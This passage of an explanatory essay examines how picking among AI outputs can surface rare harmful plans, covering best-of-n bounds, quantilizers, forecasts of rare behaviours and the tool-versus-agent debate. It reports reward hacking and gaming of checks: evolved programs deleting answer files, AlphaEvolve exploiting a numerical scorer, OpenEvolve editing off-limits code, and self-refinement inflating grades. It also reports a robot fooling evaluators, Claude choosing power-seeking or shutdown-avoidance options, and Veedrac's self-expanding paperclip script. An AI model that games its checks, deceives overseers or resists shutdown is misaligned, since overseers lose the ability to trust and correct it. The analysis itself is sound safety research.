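She should also tell the board how many plans she generated and what criterion she used to choose one. If she describes the plan as "the best of ten by first-year saving", a director can discount the saving and ask about the second year. She has to keep the count herself, since the transcript may leave out the discarded drafts.

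## How likely is selection to bring up a rare, extreme plan?

The trap in the earlier example appeared in one plan out of a hundred, so a manager who drew enough plans was almost sure to pick one with the trap. The chatbot could also write far worse and far rarer plans, such as one that saves the full 10% by switching off the factory's safety systems and hiding this from the regulator. Suppose the chatbot would write such a plan once in a billion replies to the manager's prompt.

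### One batch

Best-of-*n* can only return a plan that one of the *n* draws produced. If each draw has probability *p* of being the extreme kind, the calculation used for the traps gives

P(the chosen plan is extreme) ≤ 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ *n*·*p*.

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With forty plans and a *p* of one in a billion, the cap is one in 25 million.

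This cap doesn't depend on the manager's judgement. She reaches it only if she picks the extreme plan whenever it appears. To have a 50% chance of seeing one, she would have to draw about 690 million plans. At ten seconds per plan, that would take 220 years.

The probability *p* has to cover every wording of the extreme plan. Any particular page of text is extremely unlikely to come up, even one that describes an ordinary supplier negotiation, so the low probability of one exact text doesn't show that the plan is unlikely.

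### Ten rounds of four

Selecting over several rounds can improve a plan much faster than selecting from a single batch, but it also raises the cap on how much more likely an extreme plan can become. Picking from four drafts makes any answer at most four times as likely as accepting the first reply to the same prompt. These factors multiply, so over ten rounds any particular sequence of chosen drafts becomes at most 4¹⁰ (about 1.05 million) times as likely as it is for a user who always accepts the first answer and responds to each draft with the same requests as the manager. Adding up all the sequences that end in an extreme plan gives the same cap for the plan itself. If the accepting user would end up with it one time in a billion, the manager's chance is at most about one in a thousand.

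| How the user picks | Largest factor by which picking can raise the chance | Cap for a one-in-a-billion plan |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first answer | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| One batch of 40 | 40 | 1 in 25 million |
| Five rounds of four | 1,024 | about 1 in a million |
| Ten rounds of four | 1.05 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Fifteen rounds of four | 1.07 billion | no limit |

For rare answers, the larger of the two counts of bits is the right one, because KL divergence, at 0.9 bits or less per round, can stay small while the probability of one rare answer quadruples. A one-in-a-billion plan is about 30 bits away from a typical reply. Choosing one of four replies in each of ten rounds supplies at most two bits per round, or 20 in total. That falls ten bits short, a factor of about a thousand.

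The manager gets near the ceiling only if she favours every step towards the extreme plan. Suppose the plan is ten steps away from an ordinary one, and each reply takes the next step with probability 12.6%. An accepting user completes all ten steps about once in a billion sessions. A judge who picks the next step whenever at least one of the four replies contains it advances 42% of the time, and completes all ten about once in 6,400 sessions. If she favours only five of the steps and is indifferent to the rest, the odds drop to one in 2.5 million. If she favours nine but dislikes the tenth so much that she accepts it only when all four replies contain it, they drop to one in 11 million.

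One step the judge resists therefore cancels most of what the other nine rounds contributed. Users who compare each draft only with the previous one are most at risk, because every step then looks small.

### Quantilizers

Quantilizers, a proposal for limiting AI systems, rely on the same kind of cap. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), suggested using them in place of systems that choose the best action. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution of actions. If the distribution describes what a person might do, a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best tenth of those actions, with the likelier ones coming up more often. As an example of what Taylor wanted to avoid, MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a system that tries to win money on the stock market without regard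 to whether it causes a crash.

The guarantee follows from a short lemma, which Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states and proves. A quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction *q* and scales up the probabilities of what remains until they add up to one. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. If every action has some hidden cost of zero or more, multiplying each cost by its probability and adding up shows that

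expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the trusted distribution.

A 0.1-quantilizer can cause at most ten times as much harm on average as sampling directly from its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times as much.

Best-of-*n* obeys the same inequality with *q* = 1/*n*, because it makes no answer more than *n* times as likely. A user who regenerates until a plan clears a fixed bar is a quantilizer, with *q* = 0.1 if one plan in ten clears the bar. The manager's cruder rule of picking at random among her three favourites out of ten makes no answer more than 10/3 times as likely, which is why it cut her risk of a 1% trap to 3.3%.

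If no answer may become more than ten times as likely, the highest apparent value comes from making the top tenth of answers ten times as likely and never choosing the rest, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer does. With normally distributed quality and a perfect judge, it gains 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten, and both need ten draws on average. At equal KL divergence, as noted earlier, best-of-*n* wins more often.

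The guarantee also helps to choose *q*. Suppose the apparent savings of the chatbot's plans average 4% with a standard deviation of one point, and that hidden costs, whatever form they take, average 0.1 points per plan. Accepting the first plan saves 3.9% on average. Plans in the top tenth appear to save 5.75% on average, and their hidden costs average at most one point, so the true average is at least 4.75%. Plans in the top hundredth appear to save 6.7%, but their hidden costs could average ten points, so the guarantee allows an average loss of up to 3.3%. Picking from roughly the top fifth gives the best guarantee, an average saving of at least 4.9%.

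Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers language models and similar systems as the trusted distribution and doubts that quantilizing helps much. He argues that quantilizing makes the result more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful than the model alone. It also takes about a thousand draws to reach the top thousandth of answers. The cap is consistent with his argument because it applies equally to good and bad plans. If the only plan that would really save 10% is also a one-in-a-billion reply, a user limited to forty draws almost certainly won't find that one either.

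### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few words?

A 2021 post listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* index page argues that a quantilizer is equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only about log₂(1/*q*) bits.

A perfect optimizer limited to 20 bits chooses among about a million possible messages. A random message has about a one-in-a-million chance of being the best one, so a quantilizer that picks from the top millionth of random messages does about as well. Conversely, in a long list of strategies drawn at random from the quantilizer's distribution, one of the first few million entries will almost certainly be in the top millionth. The optimizer can give that entry's position in the list using only a few bits more than 20. The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its outputs and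 were not satisfied with that approach.

Choosing at random is not safe in itself. If the distribution consists of random motor commands to a robot, nearly all of them make it twitch on the floor, and only an extremely small *q* produces anything useful. At such a small *q*, 1/*q* is so large that the cost bound gives no useful guarantee, and the system is as dangerous as any optimizer that can send a long message.

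The equivalence is much less worrying when the distribution is good. One commenter on the post imagined people steering a coffee-making robot by joystick and succeeding about half the time. A 0.25-quantilizer over their attempts would succeed nearly always. It is equivalent to an imitator of those people plus two bits from a perfect optimizer, which amounts to the optimizer choosing one of four human attempts. Even a malicious optimizer could do little harm with that choice unless some of the attempts were already harmful.

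By the same reasoning, the manager supplies at most about 5 bits when she picks from forty plans, and 20 bits when she picks from four plans in each of ten rounds. The harm those bits can do depends on what the chatbot would write without her choices.

### How rare is the plan?

The one-in-a-billion figure was an assumption and would be hard to test. If the manager draws 1,000 plans and sees no extreme one, *p* could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate 1,000 draws would include no extreme plan 5% of the time. A batch of forty would then contain at least one extreme plan 11% of the time, and the cap for ten rounds would be useless. To support one in a billion with the same confidence, she would need about three billion draws with no extreme plan.

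A developer has another reason to want the figure, because draws add up across users. If a hundred million people each draw ten plans, they make a billion draws, and the chance that at least one person sees a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance per draw is about 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate such risks from far fewer queries. If *n* users each send one query, and query *i* produces the behaviour with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that it happens at least once is

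1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If the queries are identical, the formula is the same as for one batch. Real queries differ enormously, and much of the risk often comes from a few of them. The researchers therefore measured *p*ᵢ for each query in a small test set and extrapolated from the ten highest values to estimate the highest value in a much larger set.

The extrapolation relies on a regular pattern in the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces the behaviour one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 produces it one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 would produce the behaviour about one time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one time in 60. A behaviour that looked negligible in testing can therefore become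 fairly common for a user who sends one of the riskiest queries.

The main test used 19 pieces of dangerous information that a model should withhold, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The researchers used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of eliciting the information among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

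Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when the risk from each query is low. For example, if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, 500,000 queries have a 39% chance of producing it at least once.

Another test is closer to the manager's situation because nobody in it was trying to cause harm. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, for roles in areas such as sales and medicine. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, to avoid being shut down, or to copy itself or important information elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of the bad option were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. On questions where no prompt in the test set had raised that probability above one half,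 the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18. Answers to multiple-choice questions may not predict what a model does in open-ended work.

The forecasts reached at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Jones and colleagues generated the queries in advance and did not study users who adapt their queries to the model's replies, as a person does when hill-climbing by hand. The models also date from 2024. A more capable model may write the drastic plan far more often, because it is better at finding plans that meet the stated target. The old estimate of *p* would then no longer apply.

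### When the request asks for something extreme

A prompt can raise the probability of an extreme plan without any picking. Think of a language model as a distribution over whole documents, of which the user's prompt is the opening. Since the extreme plan together with the prompt can't be more common than the extreme plan alone,

P(extreme plan | prompt) ≤ P(extreme plan) / P(prompt).

If one document in a million opens with the manager's request, the request alone can make the extreme plan up to a million times as likely, about the same factor as ten rounds of choosing among four answers. Carey made this point in a short forum comment, arguing that a model such as GPT-3 acts like a quantilizer whose *q* is the likelihood that a human would write the prompt, so the guarantees are very weak. Gwern's estimate for his eight-word image prompt is similar, at under 20 bits (20 bits is a factor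 of about a million). Chatbots have been trained beyond pure text prediction, so the inequality describes them only loosely.

Most prompts use up very little of this allowance, because they make ordinary plans more likely. But requests can become more extreme over a conversation. The manager asks for a 10% saving, then for another 2%, then for a version without the usual objections from the safety department. The cap for ten rounds compares her with a user who sends the same kinds of request and accepts every reply, so *p* already includes the effect of the requests. If the requests give that user a 5% chance of getting the extreme plan, the cap does not protect the manager.

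In an ordinary follow-up chat, the user gets one reply per message and never chooses among alternatives, so the factor from picking is exactly 1 in every round. Any movement towards an extreme plan comes from the requests and the drafts they build on.

### Learning from the answers she rejects

The cap for rounds also assumes that the next request depends only on the draft the manager chose, but she reads all four. One plan may mention that the regulator inspects the factory only every third year. She rejects that plan as too risky, but in her next message she asks for a schedule that fits around inspections. A user who accepted the first reply would probably not have seen that fact or made the request.

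The factor of four per round still holds, but only relative to someone who reads all four replies, reacts to them as she does and then sends one back at random. That person's chance of reaching an extreme plan may be far higher than one in a billion, because the rejected plans also give that person ideas, and the arithmetic doesn't limit what people do with those ideas.

According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. A system that picks from the top hundredth of actions at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence of actions 100¹⁰ times as likely. Each step may look like something a capable person would do, even if no person would ever carry out the whole sequence.

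### When the harm has no ceiling

A cap on a plan's probability is reassuring only if we also know how much harm the plan could do. A one-in-a-billion plan that would cost the firm a billion dollars adds one dollar to the expected cost of accepting a single reply, and at most $40 to the expected cost of accepting the best of forty. If the plan would cost a trillion dollars, accepting the best of forty could add $40,000. The manager can't estimate the expected cost by sampling, because she is unlikely to see the plans that contribute most to it.

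Hidden benefits also weaken the guarantee, because they can offset hidden harms in the average. Let *k* be the largest average hidden loss in the trusted distribution, and *c* the largest hidden benefit that any single action can have. By Carey's version of Taylor's theorem, a 0.1-quantilizer can lose up to 10*k* + 9*c* relative to its apparent value. In the example above, where hidden costs average 0.1 points, allowing hidden benefits of up to one point would turn the guaranteed saving of 4.75% into a possible loss of 4.25%. Carey also proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution keeps the guarantee, and even a small departure loses it entirely.

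Carey's experiments suggest that the guarantee is a poor guide to how well quantilizers work in practice. He used three simulated tasks, among them a pinball game, and gave the systems a deliberately flawed score along with recordings of people playing. In all three, a system that maximized the flawed score did well on that score but had a low true score. Quantilizers beat it every time, although the theory gave them a guarantee only in pinball. A quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation of the human players only in a task where a simulated robot learns to hop, with *q* at 0.01. In pinball, where the guarantee applied, it did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers were trained copies of the best recordings, which Carey notes only approximate the rule in the theorem.

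## Do selection loops exploit loopholes when the generator does not plan?

The plan to switch off the factory's safety systems is a loophole plan, meaning that it satisfies the stated criterion (lower costs) in a way that the manager who set it did not intend and would reject. The caps on the plan's probability don't show whether selection finds such plans in practice. A clean test requires a generator that cannot plan, so that any loophole must come from the selection around it.

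### Evolution with blind mutation

The generator in software evolution does not plan, because the random changes that produce offspring take no account of the researcher's goal. The process works like the interactive evolution behind Picbreeder, except that a fitness function, a formula that stands in for that goal, picks the parents of each generation instead of a person. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the people running them.

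Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This typically produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. But a tall body has a high centre of gravity even when it stands still, so some runs produced static towers with high scores. Jumping needs a body and a controller that work together, whereas each random change that makes a body slightly taller raises the score by itself.

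Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower would score nothing. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better, so he watched them move. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot, the block being measured, into the air. A longer pole swings the foot higher, so the new score also rewarded tall creatures.

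GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs, found loopholes that needed fewer steps. It changes a program's code and favours the versions that pass the most tests. For a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. Breaking a program is usually much easier than mending it, so if a broken program can pass the tests, the search is likely to find one.

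In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. One program had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks to every program when the files were missing. A cost plan could do something similar if it changed the accounting method the board uses to measure savings.

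These accounts show that selection can find loopholes even when the generator has no foresight, but they don't show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists and chose from 90 submissions, so uneventful experiments had no chance of inclusion. They do think a gap between the score and the researcher's intention is probably the most common way software evolution surprises people.

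### Language models inside the loop

Instead of making random changes, a selection loop can give a language model some of the best programs so far and have it write new versions, which a separate program runs and scores. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes FunSearch, which works this way, as one of the first systems to get results on open mathematical problems with a language model. FunSearch evolved programs that built larger cap sets (collections of points with no three in a line) than mathematicians had found.

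Its successor, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of code instead of a single function. Four researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution to 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

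They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem. The clearest example is the first problem they tried. The task was to find a function *f* that keeps a large overlap with a shifted copy of itself, for every shift *t* between 0 and 1. The score was

min₀≤*t*≤₁ ∫ *f*(*x*)·*f*(*x*+*t*) d*x* / (∫ |*f*(*x*)| d*x*)².

Mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, and the best known example scored about 0.37. AlphaEvolve's scoring program estimated the integrals from the function's values at a limited number of points. Such estimates are good for smooth functions but can be badly wrong for functions that jump about between the points. Given enough time, AlphaEvolve always found a highly irregular function that exploited these errors and got an impossibly high score.

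The model did not need to know about the flaw for this to happen. If one irregular function scored well by accident, the loop could return it to the model as a good example to build on. The proven limit of 0.411 made the error obvious. The manager has a few similar limits, such as the fact that no plan can save more than the firm spends, but they are much too loose to expose the maintenance plan.

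Later systems have had similar trouble. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to evolve a program that decides which parts of a language model's working memory to delete when space runs short. The program returned a list of the items to keep, and the evaluator never checked that the list had the required length. Keeping too many items gives a program an advantage, and the loop produced one that broke the limit. The researchers added the check, corrected the evolved programs and ran the tests again.

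A second run exploited the same kind of gap by changing code that the researchers had marked as off limits. OpenEvolve did not enforce the markers, and its default prompt did not mention them to the model, so the model could break the rule without intending to. The researchers discarded that program and reported an earlier one.

### How much of the search happens inside the model

AlphaEvolve is a less clean test than Krcah's creatures because the language model contributes ideas. Georgiev and colleagues describe the model's changes to programs as intelligent modifications that follow the logic of the parent programs and the user's advice. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which built on OpenEvolve, says this kind of search relies on the model's existing reasoning abilities.

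FunSearch was closer to blind mutation than AlphaEvolve is. It used small models, did not benefit from larger ones, included only previous solutions in its prompts and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve benefits from the strongest models and needs only thousands of samples. If the two solved equally hard problems, a thousandfold reduction in samples would mean that about ten bits of selection had moved out of the loop. But some of that selection may have moved into the evolved programs rather than the model. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, each program is itself a search method that may examine millions of candidates within a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds.

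Their comparison of two models gives a more direct measure. On a simple problem about overlapping functions, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger one that cost roughly 30 times as much per word of output, so the stronger model saved only about one bit of selection. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not reach the most elaborate solutions. Occasionally mixing in calls to cheaper models sometimes gave better results than using only the strongest models, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

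For some well-known problems, the loop added almost nothing. When the model was asked to find the function that maximizes a ratio from a classical inequality, it proposed the right answer, the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, immediately or after one or two rounds, probably because it recognised the problem.

A hint in the prompt can also replace a lot of searching. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for the smallest set of points with a certain geometric property and repeatedly failed to match the best known size. When the researchers told it that this size was achievable, without explaining how, it immediately found much better constructions and eventually reached that size. Similarly, when the manager asks for another 2%, she implies that a plan with that saving exists.

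It is therefore unclear how much of AlphaEvolve's cheating came from selection and how much from the model's own knowledge of numerical methods. Someone could find out by giving the model the same task without scores and counting how often it writes functions that exploit the estimate. The experiments with blind mutation avoid this ambiguity, but AlphaEvolve's model is more like the chatbot that the manager uses.

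### When the model grades its own drafts

A user can also ask the chatbot to grade a draft, revise it based on the grade and repeat. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested such a loop on 23 human-written college application essays. For five rounds, one copy of a model graded an essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, and another copy rewrote it. The researchers also hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to grade the essays by the same criteria. Three people graded each version, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay.

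With GPT-3.5, the model's grades rose well above the human grades, which soon stopped improving and fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. Human grades for depth, detail and style improved for at most a round or so.

This experiment did not use best-of-*n* selection among drafts. The judge affected the next draft only through its grades and comments. The researchers suspect that the author and the judge, as copies of one model, misread the criteria in the same way, so the drafts drifted towards whatever both wrongly treated as good.

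The conversation history also mattered. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw each essay without the history, gave grades close to the human ones. The judge's grades differed from the human ones when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and the gap was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant, though with only 23 essays per condition the study could have missed a moderate gap. These results are a reason for the manager to ask for the grade in a new chat.

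GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human grades of its essays rose in the later rounds. Both models are several generations old. The improvement from one to the other suggests newer models may inflate their grades less, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

A loop can also succeed at its stated objective and do damage elsewhere. Pan and colleagues describe another group's study in which a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement, as judged by simulated users, and the tweets became more toxic. The engagement score did not measure toxicity, whereas in the essay experiment the grades themselves stopped tracking quality.

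### Repairing the criterion

The obvious response to a loophole is to change the score and run the loop again. The table lists five more cases from Lehman and colleagues.

| What the researchers scored | What evolution produced | What the researchers changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of simulated creatures over ten seconds | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | They let each creature settle before measuring | Falling over no longer helped |
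| Tests passed, with a limit on processor time | Programs that slept forever and used no processor time | They changed the score or banned the behaviour | Evolution eventually produced working repairs |
| Correct choices between food and poison | Networks that ignored the objects and ate every second one | They put the objects in random order | The shortcut stopped working |
| Energy of a group of carbon atoms, with lower being better | All the atoms at the same point | They banned atoms from overlapping | Evolution broke another physical law, and the physicists left the project |
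| Copying speed of self-copying programs in a test environment | Programs that recognised the test and stopped copying | They made the test inputs look like normal ones | The programs continued to get faster |

In the last case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant separately and removed it if it was faster than its parent. After he made the test inputs look normal, some organisms did the tasks that sped up their copying only about half the time, so they had an even chance of seeming slow in the test and could copy faster afterwards if they survived. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking the organisms' copying speed in their normal environment and removing any that copied faster than their ancestors.

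This last repair worked because it measured what Ofria cared about, while his earlier test measured a substitute. The manager might similarly find that her plans save money by delaying repairs until the second year, and start scoring them on two years of costs. The next winning plan may then delay the repairs until the third year. Estimating the cost of the machines over their remaining life would close all of these loopholes.

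A researcher can also limit what the generator may submit. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried their first problem again, they would only allow step functions, which are constant over intervals of equal width. If the steps fit evenly into the range of shifts, the overlap changes linearly between one whole-step shift and the next. The smallest overlap therefore occurs at a whole-step shift, so a program can check a short list of shifts without missing a smaller value between them. This set-up improved the previous bounds on several related problems.

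Stricter checking takes longer. For another problem, the researchers compared a slow scoring program that used exact fractions with a faster one that was "leaky" because it used rounded numbers. For sphere packing, they needed exact fractions and extra digits to get a reliable score. When they searched for arrangements of balls that all touch a central ball, they accepted a total overlap between balls of up to about 10⁻²⁰, which is small enough for a mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

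Another option is to check results with an independent method. For a problem about covering a small area with overlapping triangles, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the area with a geometry program and then confirmed it by sampling points. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) also uses an independent verifier. Its loop is very close to hill-climbing by hand, since each round makes one model call to improve the single best program. It reports spending $28 to break ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings.

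All these repairs need someone to build the check. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which trains a model while it searches, reports that the researchers had to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand and cover unusual cases to keep the model from exploiting loopholes. That is feasible for a geometric object with an exact definition, but a good cost plan has no such definition, so the manager must rely partly on her own judgement.

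### When the judge is a person

A person would have rejected most of these results on sight. Krcah saw the problem as soon as he watched his creatures, and the programs that scored perfectly against deleted files were obviously broken. In another of Lehman's cases, evolution produced layouts of underground rock that scored very well on a standard geological measure, but an expert said nobody with even a little experience of seismic data could mistake them for a solution. The manager would likewise reject a plan that cut all costs by closing the firm.

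This is less reassuring than it seems, because a collection of surprising results can only include loopholes that someone noticed. The networks that had to tell food from poison almost escaped notice because they made the right choices. The researchers became suspicious because the networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their input, and only a closer analysis revealed the alternating pattern. The maintenance plan could escape notice in the same way, because its first-year saving is real.

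People can also miss a flaw that is in plain view. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the training method, in which people watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, usually within three to five seconds. A reward model trained on these choices then guided the training of the robot's controller, as in RLHF for chatbots.

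The controller started with random movements and did not need a plan to deceive the evaluators. An accidental movement that put the hand in front of the object probably looked like progress, so the evaluators preferred it and training made it more common. For other robot tasks in the project, the contractors were told to judge only what they saw in the clip, which was sensible but meant that they judged by appearance. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth. The evaluators' goal stayed the same, but they could now see whether the robot had achieved it. A column for second-year costs would help the manager in the same way.

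These evaluators also did far more selecting than an ordinary user. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about 900 comparisons, which provide at most 900 bits, while the manager's ten rounds of choosing among four options provide at most 20. The reward model then extended the human judgements to the rest of the training. Across the whole project, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

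A user who works by hand is much less likely to encounter a rare loophole than an automated loop is. If a loophole appears in one draft out of a thousand, a batch of forty drafts contains it about 4% of the time, and an automated run of 5,000 contains it more than 99% of the time. The difference is smaller for loopholes that grow in steps, like Krcah's poles, because each round can start from the previous winner.

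People can also revise their criterion as they go. Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without such revision, using a program in place of the human evaluators. When all the feedback came at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from clips of early play, and nothing corrected it as the play changed. Feedback throughout training helped prevent this.

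A manager who ranks every batch by first-year saving is in the same position as the system that got all its feedback at the start. If she reads each winning plan and notices something she dislikes, she can add a criterion for it before the next round. But she would probably miss flaws as well hidden as those that Wen's evaluators missed, and so would not add criteria for them.

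## Is a person with an oracle as dangerous as a system that searches for itself?

When the manager compares ten plans and keeps the one that looks best, she goes through the same steps as a planning program. The case for oracles holds only if it matters who takes those steps. Writers on AI safety have argued about this since at least 2012, partly because they disagree about where the danger comes from. Some think it comes from strong optimization, whoever does the optimizing. Others think it comes from removing the person who could refuse. Still others expect the question to stop mattering because users will replace the person with a script.

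### Inspecting a plan that a machine found

*Tools versus agents*, a forum post about Karnofsky's proposal, gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one that kills everyone and one that cures all diseases and makes everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while the user of a tool could read both and choose the second.

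Yudkowsky was worried about plans that people can't judge, unlike those two. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he points out that when a chess program recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an oracle recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as the oracle predicts. If the user required plans that she could understand, the oracle would be optimizing her reaction to an explanation. That can go wrong, as in Yudkowsky's story of the patient who is told that death is certain.

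Karnofsky replied in the comments with a procedure. He supposed that someone had built a practical approximation of AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximizing agent. The program would calculate the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about the policy's effects, but contain no code for carrying it out. If the policy looked destructive, the developers would adjust the program, for example by changing what it maximizes, and run it again until the policy "appears safe and desirable". People would then implement the policy by other means. After enough good results, the developers might automate more of the process. Karnofsky thought this would work better than developing a theory of safe AI first, because the developers could learn from experiments.

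In his procedure, the developers do hill-climbing by hand, adjusting the criterion instead of the answer, and stop when the policy looks safe. How well this works depends heavily on what share of policies are harmful to begin with. Suppose the developers catch nine harmful policies out of ten and never reject a good one. If half of all policies are harmful, 9% of the accepted ones will be harmful. If 99% are harmful, the figure is 91%. Yudkowsky believed that the vast majority of goals that look plausible at first would be fatal in a very capable system. Karnofsky was reasoning from ordinary software, where most versions are harmless and testing finds most of the faults.

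Yudkowsky replied first with the technical objection that AIXI predicts only its own sensory inputs, so nobody could read off what one of its policies would do to the outside world. His other objection applies more widely. A user who asks about a plan's effects means the effects she cares about. Suppose a plan frees up a great deal of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A program that doesn't know people value music has no basis for including this in its answer, and a program that lists every change will never finish.

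Karnofsky replied that software developers solve problems like this all the time. He couldn't make sense of Google Maps' internal calculations, but its map shows him what a route will do. Yudkowsky thought the comparison was too easy and mentioned the algorithm that won the Netflix Prize for film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and the reasons for its recommendations would be much harder to extract. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good ways of seeing why it made a recommendation and asked for examples of software where the tool approach had failed, but the two did not reach agreement.

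Both men were discussing a machine that searches far more options than its user could read. The manager can choose only from plans she has read. She may still misjudge them, but no hidden process has compared a billion plans and shown her the one she is most likely to misjudge. This is an advantage of an oracle that doesn't search, although a smaller one if the model's training has already selected for replies that people approve of.

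### A better way to get paperclips

Yudkowsky's argument concerns oracles that search. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the forum writer Veedrac extends the worry to oracles that don't. In Veedrac's story, a careful developer builds a language model that has no wants, keeps no memory between replies, and can do the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought at a time. The developer asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. He then types "whats a better way?" and gets back a short script.

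The script prompts the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips, then prompts it to write code that implements each idea, and runs the code. Veedrac stresses that the model needed no hidden motive to produce the script. It only had to recognise that language models can write simple programs and that trying many ideas automatically might work.

The developer reads the script and decides not to run it, but Veedrac describes what might have happened if he had. The code might have crashed, or it might have placed a dozen orders with online shops. (The printed script misspells a variable name, so each request for code would leave out the idea it was supposed to implement.) In the worst case, one call to the model detects that the separate attempts are badly coordinated and writes code to fix this. Later calls improve that code and spread to other machines in the developer's cluster. One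 branch starts recording its results in a database, outperforms the others and shuts them down. Veedrac says that the system evolves "around the model", which never becomes any smarter.

*Tools want to become agents* gives a more general reason to expect such answers. A good plan makes the best use of its owner's resources, including the AI, so the best plan will often involve giving the AI more to do.

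In Veedrac's story, forbidding the model to call itself doesn't solve the problem, because it suggests using another model instead. When the developer says that people will run a paperclip factory and the model will only advise them, the model helps them invent self-replicating nanotechnology. People control the factory, but anyone who sends it the wrong instructions could now kill everybody. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, because this puts dangerous things within reach.

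The developer read only one reply to each question, so he did no selecting. The script came from the model's training and from the words "better way". The story is therefore weak evidence about searching by hand, but it is an argument that an oracle's base distribution may already contain dangerous plans that come up on request. If the model writes such a plan in one reply out of three, limiting the user to ten draws gives little protection. If it does so in one out of a billion, asking twice is very unlikely to produce the plan. Veedrac doesn't estimate how often a model would write one.

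Systems such as AlphaEvolve have the same structure as Veedrac's script, and they exploited flaws in their scoring code. But their loops only had to raise a score, whereas the script carries out each idea in the world.

### Agency and optimization

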